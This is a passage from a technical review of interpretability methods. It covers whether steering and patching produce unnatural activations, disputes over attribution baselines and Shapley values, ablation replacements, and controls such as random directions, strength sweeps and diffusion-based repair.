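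Restricted DAS also mostly seemed not to rely on unnatural activations. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases across three tasks when the ordinary DAS direction and only one high-variance direction were excluded. None of those 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. A likely explanation, and the one Wu and colleagues would give, is that the real signal extends over many directions, so some of it remains after the main ones are excluded.

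Qwen was the exception. On "is" or "are", Liu and Chen flagged 49 of 154 successes with one high-variance direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded, or about 30% each time. The two searches used the same sites and seeds, so their results are probably not independent. On "he" or "she", the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the flagged cases came from the last token at layer 20, where whole-activation patches produced none. The neurons involved are active on natural inputs, but the intervention drove them outside their usual range, so these cases resemble the hijack pathways more than the silent ones.

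Liu and Chen call these successes candidates. Without planted pathways, they can't switch off the suspected mechanism to check, and clamping one layer may cause later layers to compensate, which would distort the score.

The low rates elsewhere should be read with similar caution. As a control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, where they knew which successes had used the wrong mechanism. The test caught 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. If half of all successes in an ordinary model depended on unusual combinations of normal values, the test would flag only about 1% of all successes. The results are therefore good evidence that, at least on these simple tasks, common interventions rarely drive single neurons outside their natural range in a way that determines the answer, but they provide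 hardly any evidence about combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention.

### What a successful intervention can support

Unnatural activations undermine claims about control the least. If adding a vector makes a model refuse harmful requests, the vector controls refusal, whether or not it works through a unit that natural inputs never activate. These claims are about behaviour, so observing the behaviour is direct evidence for them. But an effect that relies on a hidden pathway may not carry over to new contexts, as when Grant and colleagues' steered network switched from A to C.

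Unnatural activations are a slightly bigger problem for claims of sufficiency, such as the claim that setting a subspace to a certain value is enough to produce a behaviour. In the three-entry network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is enough to change the output from 1 to 5, so the claim is true of the intervention. But natural changes along this direction don't determine the output, because the second entry never changes on natural inputs and changing the first entry alone doesn't affect the output.

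Claims of necessity usually rest on ablation, which can miss a real dependence when the network holds a second copy of the information. Ablation can also suggest a dependence that isn't there. In the network with cancelling entries, the activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Setting h₂ to 0 changes y to 2 and reverses the answer, so h₂ looks necessary. But setting both h₁ and h₂ to 0 leaves y at −1. So the network needs h₂ to match h₁, but it doesn't need the information in h₂. Ablating random directions as a control would probably not reveal the error, because a random direction is unlikely to disrupt the match between h₁ and h₂.

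An unnatural activation casts the most doubt on the claim that an intervention has revealed the network's natural mechanism. Correct behaviour is necessary for that claim but far from sufficient, particularly when an optimiser chose the intervention to produce that behaviour. A high clamping score is a reason to doubt the claim. A low score rules out the more obvious hidden pathways but not the in-range ones. Patching a whole activation from a real run is safer, because the site at least receives a natural activation, and Liu and Chen flagged none of these patches in unmodified models. It is also less precise, since a whole activation carries everything the other run had computed at that site. The more narrowly an intervention isolates one direction, the more likely it is to separate things that always occur together in the network.

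Many interpretations of probe readings after an intervention are claims about the natural mechanism, often implicitly. "The network now represents this statement as true" means that later layers process the altered activation as they process activations from true statements. A higher truth score and the answer TRUE are consistent with that claim but don't establish it. In the ReLU example, the probe and the output both indicated A while the network was using a unit that no natural A activation had ever switched on.

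## What does the dispute over attribution baselines show?

An attribution method divides a model's output among the features of its input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. To measure a feature's contribution, it compares the actual output with the output when the feature is absent. Most models can't process an input with a piece missing, so the researcher has to replace the feature with some other value, called the baseline. This often creates an input unlike anything in the training data, so researchers have argued for years about a problem much like the one with probes on altered activations.

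Zero is the most common baseline, but it rarely means that a feature is absent. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts health risks partly from blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so setting the feature to zero represents a patient in extreme danger, not a missing measurement.

### Integrated gradients under two baselines

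The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature. It fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

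Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The function f(x, y) = xy outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). Its gradient with respect to x is y, and its gradient with respect to y is x.

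| Baseline | Output at baseline | Contribution of x | Contribution of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

With the first baseline, y contributes three times as much as x, but with the second it contributes half as much as x. We can't use completeness to decide which is right, because both rows add up to 6. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, but both baselines pass that check.

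### One baseline or many?

Sundararajan and colleagues use a single baseline, which should contain no signal. For images they recommend a black image. For text they set every word's vector to zero, which they acknowledge is not a valid input. They argue that it still works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zero length represents a word with no importance. That may be true of many models, but it depends on how each one was trained.

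"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" warns that a rival method might produce artefacts because it queries the model on combinations of input and baseline that are very different from its training data. Integrated gradients has a milder version of the same weakness. The points it uses between a black image and a photograph are darker copies of the photograph, but the points between zero and a sentence's word vectors usually don't match any words.

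A single baseline also gives no credit to any feature that already equals its baseline value, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero. With a black baseline, for example, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss averaging over many baselines instead, such as images drawn from the training data. In the example above, averaging over the two baselines gives contributions of 2.75 and 3.25. The result no longer depends on one arbitrary baseline, but it does depend on which baselines the researcher includes and how often. Sturmfels and colleagues also point out that a blend of two training images is usually not a natural image.

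One attempt to compare baselines removed the pixels ranked highest under each one and measured how far the model's output fell. A blurred copy of the image did especially well as a baseline when the test also removed pixels by blurring. This is much like checking a steering vector with the probe that produced it.

### Conditioning on the data or intervening?

The sharpest disagreement concerns Shapley values, which come from game theory. To compute them, a researcher reveals the input's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. At each step, the researcher has to fill in the features that are still hidden. Interventional Shapley values fill them in from randomly chosen examples, regardless of the features already revealed, while conditional (or on-manifold) Shapley values use only examples that match the revealed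 features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version with a simple case. Two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first one. For the input (1, 1), revealing the second feature before the first raises the conditional expectation of the output from 0.5 to 1, because the first feature must then also be 1. Revealing it after the first adds nothing. The second feature's conditional Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0.25, although the model ignores that feature. Its interventional value is 0.

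Another model outputs 11x₁ − 10x₂. Since the two features are always equal in the data, it gives the same answers as the first model on every real input.

| Model | Interventional values for (1, 1) | Conditional values for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The interventional values differ because they use the models' outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur. Training can't determine those outputs, for the same reason it can't determine a probe's weight along a direction in which natural activations don't vary.

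*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) treats the choice between interventional and conditional values as a trade-off. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only features it uses, but computing them involves running the model on inputs outside its training distribution. Conditional values are true to the data but can credit a feature the model ignores. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with features that were.

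Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version by treating the model as a system whose inputs anyone can set. The model's output at (1, 0) is then a fact about the system, even if (1, 0) never occurs in the world. This defense is good if the question is which inputs affect the output, since the second model does depend heavily on x₂.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, reply that training does not control a model's behaviour away from its data, and that a developer could exploit this. They trained a network on census data to predict who earned over $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. An auditor who looked only at the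 interventional values might conclude that the fine-tuning had removed a bias, even though the predictions had hardly changed.

Frye and colleagues also tested both versions on synthetic data in which a few outliers broke the usual correlations in 5 of their 20 features. The model detected every outlier. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the most credit. Interventional explanations were wrong in about a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional ones were wrong far less often. The interventional method fills in features at random, which also breaks correlations and so creates new outliers. An outlier detector is the hardest case for this method because it is built to react to unusual inputs, so the errors might be less frequent with other models.

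Chen and colleagues tested each version on a task that should suit it. For loan applicants, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set them to their averages one by one, and recorded the model's predicted risk of default. The interventional ranking lowered the risk much faster. This result follows from arithmetic, as does the rise in a linear probe's score after steering. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average.

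In their second, more informative test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones because they spread credit across the group. Training a linear model that spread its weights over correlated genes instead worked about as well, and took seconds rather than six hours.

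When features are independent, the two versions agree, so Chen and colleagues suggest looking for a way to rewrite the inputs as independent factors. This would be hard for activations, because uncorrelated features can still depend on each other. A researcher can easily remove correlations by rotating and rescaling the activations, but that doesn't guarantee independence. For example, t and t² are uncorrelated when t is distributed symmetrically around zero, even though t determines t².

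### Retraining after removal

If a classifier fails after the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest are removed, either those pixels mattered or the altered image was too different from the classifier's training images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed retraining to separate these explanations. Its test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch on these images, and measures their accuracy.

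They first replaced pixels at random in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original network was 76.7% accurate on intact images. With 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the drop occurred because the original network had not been trained on images like these.

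A small artificial dataset shows how misleading the test can be without retraining. Only 4 of its 16 features carried information, and Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked them last. Removing the uninformative features first still quickly reduced the original model's accuracy, which made the worst possible ranking look good. Retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed.

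On real images, the standard attribution methods, including integrated gradients, did no better under ROAR than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better. But ROAR doesn't measure exactly what an attribution method is meant to find. Suppose two features carry the same information and the model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first, but removing it doesn't reduce a retrained model's accuracy, because the new model can use the second. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that ROAR would then make the correct method look bad.

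Removing pixels can also leave information behind. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, if a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry the attributions are.

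Retraining a model, like refitting a probe, tests whether the information survived the removal, not whether the original model used it. But refitting changes much less, because a retrained network can learn new features, whereas a refitted linear probe can only find a new direction in the original network's activations. If the researcher removes the same direction from every activation, the refitted probe also can't infer the label from the pattern of removals, as a retrained network can from a bird-shaped hole in an image. It might be able to if the researcher removes different features from each example.

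### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of this argument. They say that, for a single trained model, confidence clearly fell because the features were replaced. They think the real problem is that the size of the change may depend on things an explanation should not reflect.

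One example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its answer for "terrible", a researcher replaces the word with a mask token and measures the change in confidence. The mask token never appeared in the classifier's training on this task, so the output for it depends largely on the starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. This method could therefore produce very different explanations of the same answer from two equally good classifiers.

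Their remedy is to add to the training data a copy of each example that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random, with the same label. This made the models much more robust to missing words and lowered their accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. Some ways of removing words produced more familiar inputs than others, but choosing among them helped much less than changing the training.

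Unlike ROAR, this method can explain a single prediction by the model that someone will use. But the developer has to plan for it, because explaining a retrained model doesn't explain one already in use. The method also depends on the label still being correct after the removal, which is questionable if the missing 95% of a review includes every word of opinion.

### What should replace an ablated activation?

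Ablation raises the baseline question inside the network. Researchers mainly use four replacements:

- Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation copies the component's output from another input, as in patching.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.

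*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds the optimal constant by starting from the component's average and adjusting it by gradient descent to lower the model's prediction error.

Suppose a component outputs 5 on nine inputs out of ten and 15 on the tenth, and the network answers correctly only if later layers receive the value they normally would.

| Ablation | Replacement | Share of answers that become wrong |
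|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | 6 | 100% |
| Resample | 5 or 15 | 18% |
| Optimal | 5 | 10% |

Zero and mean ablation make the component look essential because later layers never receive 0 or 6 on natural inputs. Replacing its output with a constant 5 shows that the network needs the component's variation on only one input in ten. Real networks tolerate small changes much better than this one, so the differences will usually be smaller. Nothing in optimal ablation's objective keeps the constant close to natural values, a weakness that is not visible in this example.

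Zero and mean ablation can disagree even when the network responds smoothly. Let a be the activation of a feature and s the sensitivity of the output to it. Replacing a with a constant c lowers the output by roughly s(a − c), and the average over many inputs is

average s × (average a − c) + covariance of s and a

Zero ablation sets c = 0, so both terms contribute. Mean ablation sets c to the average of a, which leaves only the covariance. If s averages 2, a averages 3 and the covariance is −0.5, zero ablation lowers the output by 5.5 on average, while mean ablation raises it by 0.5. When Guo and colleagues zero-ablated sparse autoencoder features, the covariance was the larger of the two terms in 17% to 52% of their estimates, depending on the language model.

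Recent comparisons confirm that the choice of replacement can change a study's results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup attention heads behind self-repair in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUROC for finding backups of 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.75 with mean ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.70 with random noise that matched the natural mean and spread. Ranking them by the effect of ablating heads in combination gave between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements, so ablating heads in combination improved the results more than changing the replacement did.

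*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared attribution methods, which aim to find the parts of a network that matter for a task. Gradient-based methods that did well when the test replaced activations with those from another input did much worse when it set activations to zero. A ranking of these methods may therefore hold for only one kind of ablation.

Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but calls zero arbitrary, with no reason to expect it to be neutral, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, prefers zero because it removes both a head's average output and its variation, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. It also found that mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads.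 That is a weak reason to prefer zero, since the larger differences under zero ablation could come from giving the model an unnatural value. The study partly allows for this by treating a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal".

### Attributing a probe's own score

Researchers have recently begun using attribution methods to explain a probe's score. Even for a linear probe, the attributions depend on the baseline. The truth probe in the first section had weights (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −2.3, and it gave the activation (2, −1) a score of −1.9. With a baseline of zero, the activation's two entries contribute 1.2 and −0.8, so the first seems to support "true". With a baseline of (2.5, 1), halfway between the class averages, they contribute −0.3 and −1.6, so both count against "true". The second baseline is easier to interpret because the probe's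 score there is 0, so the contributions add up to the full score of −1.9.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace a probe's score further back, to features in earlier layers. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, a model that approximates the MLP's output using a few active features. They then calculate how each feature influences the probe's score, holding attention and other nonlinear steps fixed. For comparison, they do the same for the score of the model's next token.

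Some features appear only in the graph for the probe, some only in the graph for the next token, and some in both. Palit and colleagues ablated each group in Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the results for the first two groups:

| Concept | Original probe score | Score without probe-only features | Next tokens changed | Score without token-only features | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
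| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separate mechanisms. Their experiment shows that their graphs predict the effects of ablation well, which was not guaranteed because the graphs are linear approximations. But the separation depends a lot on how they chose the groups of features. They selected the probe-only features for their influence on the probe and excluded any that were important for the next token in the other graph. And for every concept except sentiment, ablating the features that appear in both graphs changed the probe's score more than ablating the probe-only features did. For truthfulness, ablating these shared features removed 93% of the score and changed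 67% of the next tokens.

The scores after ablation are also hard to interpret. The paper doesn't state what value replaces an ablated feature, so the altered activations could be far from natural ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the probe-only features for sentiment moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude, but the new score is positive and about five times as far from zero. The model might now represent the text as positive, or the score might be wrong because the activation is unlike any the probe was trained on.

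The reported accuracies don't help settle the dispute, partly because they belong to a different probe. Palit and colleagues trace the score of a difference-of-means probe, but the accuracies they report, between 80% and 90% for Gemma, come from a covariance-corrected version. The two versions can differ considerably, as the first section showed. Even the corrected probe was only 55% accurate for truthfulness in Llama, so there was little detection of truthfulness to explain.

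### Where the comparison with probes breaks down

A classifier's output on an image full of grey pixels may be a poor guide to how the classifier behaves on ordinary images, but it is still a fact about the classifier, which is all that Janzing and colleagues' defence of intervening requires. The defence therefore covers a network's output after an ablation, but not a probe's reading, because the probe isn't part of the network.

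Hase and colleagues' remedy is also hard to apply to probes. They could train on incomplete reviews because each one kept the label of the original, but the right label for a false statement steered towards truth is unclear, as discussed in the first section.

Steering also has no baseline to improve, because it adds something rather than trying to represent the absence of something. A better replacement value can make an ablation less unnatural, but with steering the researcher can only change the direction, the strength or the site.

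## Which checks make a reading on altered activations credible?

The usual control for steering replaces the steering vector with a random vector of the same size, added at the same site. If random vectors change the result just as much, the change depends little on the steering direction. This control can reveal general damage to the model, but not a probe that misreads the steering direction. Other checks can reveal that error, but they miss other errors.

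### Random directions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied whether models settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning. They fitted a difference-of-means probe on activations from just before the reasoning began, steered along the probe's direction while the model wrote, and counted how many yes-or-no answers flipped. As a control, they steered with a new random vector for each question, perpendicular to the probe's direction and of the same length.

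The probe's direction flipped more answers than random vectors did in all five models and all four tasks. But the random vectors' flip rate also rose with strength, levelling off at around 50%, which is what we would expect from a model that is answering at random, regardless of the question. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Cox and colleagues steered along the probe's direction only on questions the model had answered correctly, but drew the control questions at random.

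A credible check needs more than one random vector, because a single vector may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Rates under steering along the probe's direction still differed from those under the random direction by 18 to 34 points, in the intended directions.

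A test against B random directions can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that 100 directions were too few, because correcting for three comparisons raised the minimum p-value to 0.03, above their threshold of 0.01. They used 320 of each kind. Each direction needs its own pass over the test set, so a proper control can take hundreds of times as much compute as the experiment it checks.

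Two pushes of the same length can also differ in how unusual they are. If natural activations vary less along the random direction, the random push may do more damage just because it goes further outside the natural range.

We can match the steering vector's variance as well as its length by mixing two random directions, one with high variance and one with low. Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 5 along the steering vector, and of 10 and 1 along two uncorrelated random directions. Then 0.49 times the high-variance direction plus 0.87 times the low-variance one has length 1 and a variance of 0.24 × 100 + 0.76 × 1, or about 25, which gives the same standard deviation as the steering vector.

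Luo, Liang and Xuan instead matched the pushes by scaling every direction until it disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They compared a vector that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with three kinds of random direction. The first kind could point anywhere. The second stayed within the eight directions of greatest variance, which partly matches variance. For the third, they rebuilt the steering vector after reversing each pair of training examples at random. The real vector had an average effect of 4.23.

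| Random directions | Effect at the 95th percentile | Number that beat the real vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Eight highest-variance directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Rebuilt with random reversals | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The real vector stands out much less against the second and third kinds of control. But these control directions often partly align with it, and all four that beat it had a cosine with it above 0.8. The spread of 0.34 implies that nearly all of the steering vector lay within the eight highest-variance directions, so any control confined to those directions will partly overlap with the vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan therefore recommend publishing the cosines alongside the test.

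A random control can also miss a confound built into the steering vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) standardised steering effects against five random vectors of equal length. The average effect was 4.9 with the original answer letters, 0.0 with the letters reversed and 5.5 with direct answers. Part of the vector probably encoded which letter to choose, so reversing the letters made that part counteract the rest. Random vectors don't contain this confound, so only a change of answer format could reveal it.

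Probe readings also need a control for the steering vector's direct effect on the score. Adding αv to the activations directly adds α(w′·v) to the score of a later probe with weights w′, so v would raise the score more than random vectors even if the intervening layers responded to neither. A fairer control than a random vector keeps the part of v that lies along w′ and randomises the rest, without changing the total length. It makes the same direct contribution as v, so any remaining difference in score comes from the network's response.

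### Strength sweeps

A result at a single strength may come from a push too weak to matter or so strong that it breaks the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) makes strengths comparable across layers and models by dividing the length of the added vector by the average length of natural activations at that layer. For example, multiplying a vector of length 2 by an α of 5 gives an added vector of length 10, so if natural activations have an average length of 50, the relative strength is 0.2.

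A sweep of steering strengths should include zero, which must reproduce the unsteered result, and negative values, which should have the opposite effect. When Luo, Liang and Xuan reversed their vector, its effect changed from 4.23 to −3.90.

Cox and colleagues planned to sweep up to a steering strength of 20, but most of their sweeps ended early because the model stopped giving readable answers. They left out any strength with fewer than 20 readable answers. This cutoff is sensible, but a flip rate based only on readable answers excludes the runs that steering damaged most. Researchers should report the share of unreadable answers next to the flip rate.

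Having many strengths to choose from also makes it easy to report the most flattering one. Raj guards against this by choosing the strength on one set of questions and testing it on another. The chosen strength must not reduce the model's accuracy on three general benchmarks by more than a set limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behavioural and the accuracy tests on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% passed. The behavioural gains carried over well to new questions (rank correlation 0.945), so most failures were probably on accuracy.

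For a probe at a later layer, a smooth rise in the score is weak evidence, because the direct contribution α(w′·v) is linear in α. Subtracting that line and plotting the remainder is more informative. Weak steering isn't necessarily safe either, because Liu and Chen's planted pathways often needed only a small push.

### Prompts that induce the same property

A prompt can often produce the same behaviour as steering while leaving the activations natural. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure the change that a prompt causes as follows:

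1. Add an instruction to the original prompt, such as one to be sycophantic, and generate a reply.
2. Run the original prompt again, followed by the same reply.
3. At each token of the reply, subtract the second run's activation from the first's.

Both runs contain the same reply, so the difference in activations comes from the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting Llama-3.2-3B changed its activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

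Suppose a prompt shifts the activations at four tokens by 0, 6, 0 and 0 along some direction. Steering all four equally, with the same average shift, moves each by 1.5. The second token then gets a quarter of the shift the prompt gave it, and the other three move even though the prompt left them unchanged. A linear probe averaged over tokens would give both runs the same score.

Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a steering method that sets the steering strength at each token based on the activation there. It outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially among highly coherent replies. This suggests that part of the damage from ordinary steering comes from changing activations at tokens where a prompt would not change them.

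To check a probe, a researcher can find prompts and steering strengths that change the model's answers by the same amount, then compare the probe's scores. If prompted runs score about 2 and steered runs about 8, an 8 on a steered run doesn't mean what it would on natural activations. The comparison needs no training. But a prompt can change more than the trait being measured. For example, an instruction to be sycophantic also changes things other than sycophancy, and the probe may react to the instruction itself. Equal scores also don't show that the model reached its answers in the same way.

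### Training probes on altered activations

A researcher could include altered activations in the probe's training data, but would need to label them. Labelling an activation "true" because it was steered towards truth assumes that the steering worked, which is what the probe was supposed to establish. Suppose the training set contains false statements labelled "false" and steered copies of them labelled "true". The two classes differ only by αv, so the probe learns to detect v. If a random vector were added instead, the probe would learn to detect that in the same way.

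Keeping the original label avoids this circularity but changes what the probe tests. If "Chicago is in Canada" is still labelled "false" after steering, the probe tests whether the statement's original truth value is still readable despite the push. Labels can also come from the model's subsequent behaviour, as in Fan and colleagues' probes for steering success. In that case, the test set should include steering directions absent from training, because the probe may only have learned which of the training directions work.

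Tasks with a known generating process could provide better labels. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models long sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal predictor tracks the "belief state", the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Balcells and colleagues could calculate it exactly, and linear probes at the best layers recovered it with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

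The belief state also determines what the model should predict:

next-token probabilities = belief state × M

where each row of M lists one hidden state's token probabilities. Suppose there are two hidden states, which emit the letter F with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. A belief state of (0.25, 0.75) then implies a probability of 0.375 for F. If a researcher edits an activation to encode this belief and the model gives F a probability near 0.375, the label has support that doesn't come from the probe.

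Balcells and colleagues edited the belief subspace by patching and steering. Predictions stayed about as good as normal when they inserted the appropriate belief and became much worse when they inserted an unrelated one. They trained their probes only on natural activations, but the same tasks could supply labels for altered ones. Those labels wouldn't always be unique, because different beliefs can imply the same next-token probabilities. No formula supplies labels for properties like truth or deception, so a probe validated on these tasks might still fail on those properties.

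### Making the intervention more natural

Instead of testing the reading, a researcher can try to keep the altered activation closer to natural ones. The counterfactual latent loss of Grant and colleagues penalises a patched activation ĥ for differing from h_CL, the average of natural activations with the intended values:

loss = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is cosine similarity. If h_CL is (3, 4) and the patch produces (3, 1), the squared distance is 9 and the cosine is 0.82, so the loss is 4.5 − 0.41 = 4.09. A perfect match gives −0.5.

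A version of this loss reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 in their synthetic task. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they added the loss to the usual DAS objective with a small weight, and the distance fell while the intervention succeeded as often as before. They caution that smaller displacement doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The method also needs labels for every variable in the hypothesis, and on curved data the average itself may be unnatural.

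The loss pulls the patched activation towards an average that an accurate probe already classifies as having the intended value. A high probe score at the patched site is therefore almost guaranteed, so the loss doesn't make the reading there more informative.

Steering along a fitted curve is meant for curved data. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* fitted a smooth closed curve through a model's average activations for the seven weekdays, then steered along it at layer 28 of 32. The model's outputs strayed from its natural range of answers by an average distance of 0.34 when steered along the curve and 0.93 along a straight line. For months, letters and ages, the curve did 2.6 to 3 times as well as the line.

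Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, question whether the points between weekdays represent anything in the model. When they steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed rapidly in between. Steering at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly, but few layers remain after it to amplify or suppress the change.

They also looked for natural text whose activations would fall in the gaps between weekdays. They took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, made copies ending in each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven versions to remove the context's contribution. The remaining activations formed seven separate clusters. Times of day didn't fill the gaps either. Steering halfway to the next day along the curve changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long push off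 the curve changed it by one to two hours.

An activation on the fitted curve can still be off-distribution. Steering all the way to another weekday's average is safer than stopping between two days. This problem may be less serious for continuous quantities, such as the means in *The Shape of Beliefs*, than for weekdays, which are discrete. Gupta and colleagues also found that the output scores of weekday names accounted for a substantial part of the step-like pattern.

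A fitted curve requires labelled examples and a decision about how the classes connect. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoid both in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* by learning the geometry from distances between the model's output distributions. Their method gave more natural outputs than the better of the earlier methods for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages. They claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth surface can be learned, not that activations truly lie on one.

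In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on a billion natural activations, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic samples. To repair a steered activation, they mix it half and half with random noise and have the model remove the noise in 20 steps. At equal fluency, the repaired runs expressed the target concept more strongly than runs with ordinary steering.

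The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU. The model handles each token separately, so it can't detect unnatural combinations across positions. Luo, Feng and colleagues suggest that its loss might also flag unusual activations, but they leave this to future work.

### Does the repair also undo the change?

How much of a push survives the diffusion repair depends on how much natural activations vary in that direction. Suppose they are normally distributed along it, with standard deviation σ on the scale where the noise has standard deviation 1, and independent of the other directions. With an ideal diffusion model and a half-and-half mix, the average share of the push that survives is

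σ/√(σ² + 1)

The repair keeps 95% of a push in a direction where σ = 3, 71% where σ = 1 and 10% where σ = 0.1. It therefore removes most of a push in a low-variance direction, where probes are especially likely to misread. But it would also remove a real change that the network encodes in such a direction.

Luo, Feng and colleagues' examples are consistent with this partial loss. They steered towards an "evil" persona at a strength of 3 with the repair and 2 without it, chosen to give the same fluency score. The repaired replies expressed the persona more strongly, so the repair did more than weaken the steering.

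To check whether the repair has undone the intervention, a researcher can measure the activation's component along the steering vector, the probe's score and the model's answer before and after the repair. If the component disappears and the answer reverts, the repair has removed the intervention and the test is uninformative. If the component survives but the answer reverts, the original effect probably depended on something unnatural about the activation. This isn't certain, because in Grant and colleagues' ReLU example, projection also reversed a success that came from an ordinary unit.

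The repair should also be tested on unsteered activations as a control. In Llama8B, applying it to them raised the model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. If the repair noticeably changes the probe's scores on unsteered activations, its effect on steered ones will be hard to interpret.

### A truth probe read four layers after steering

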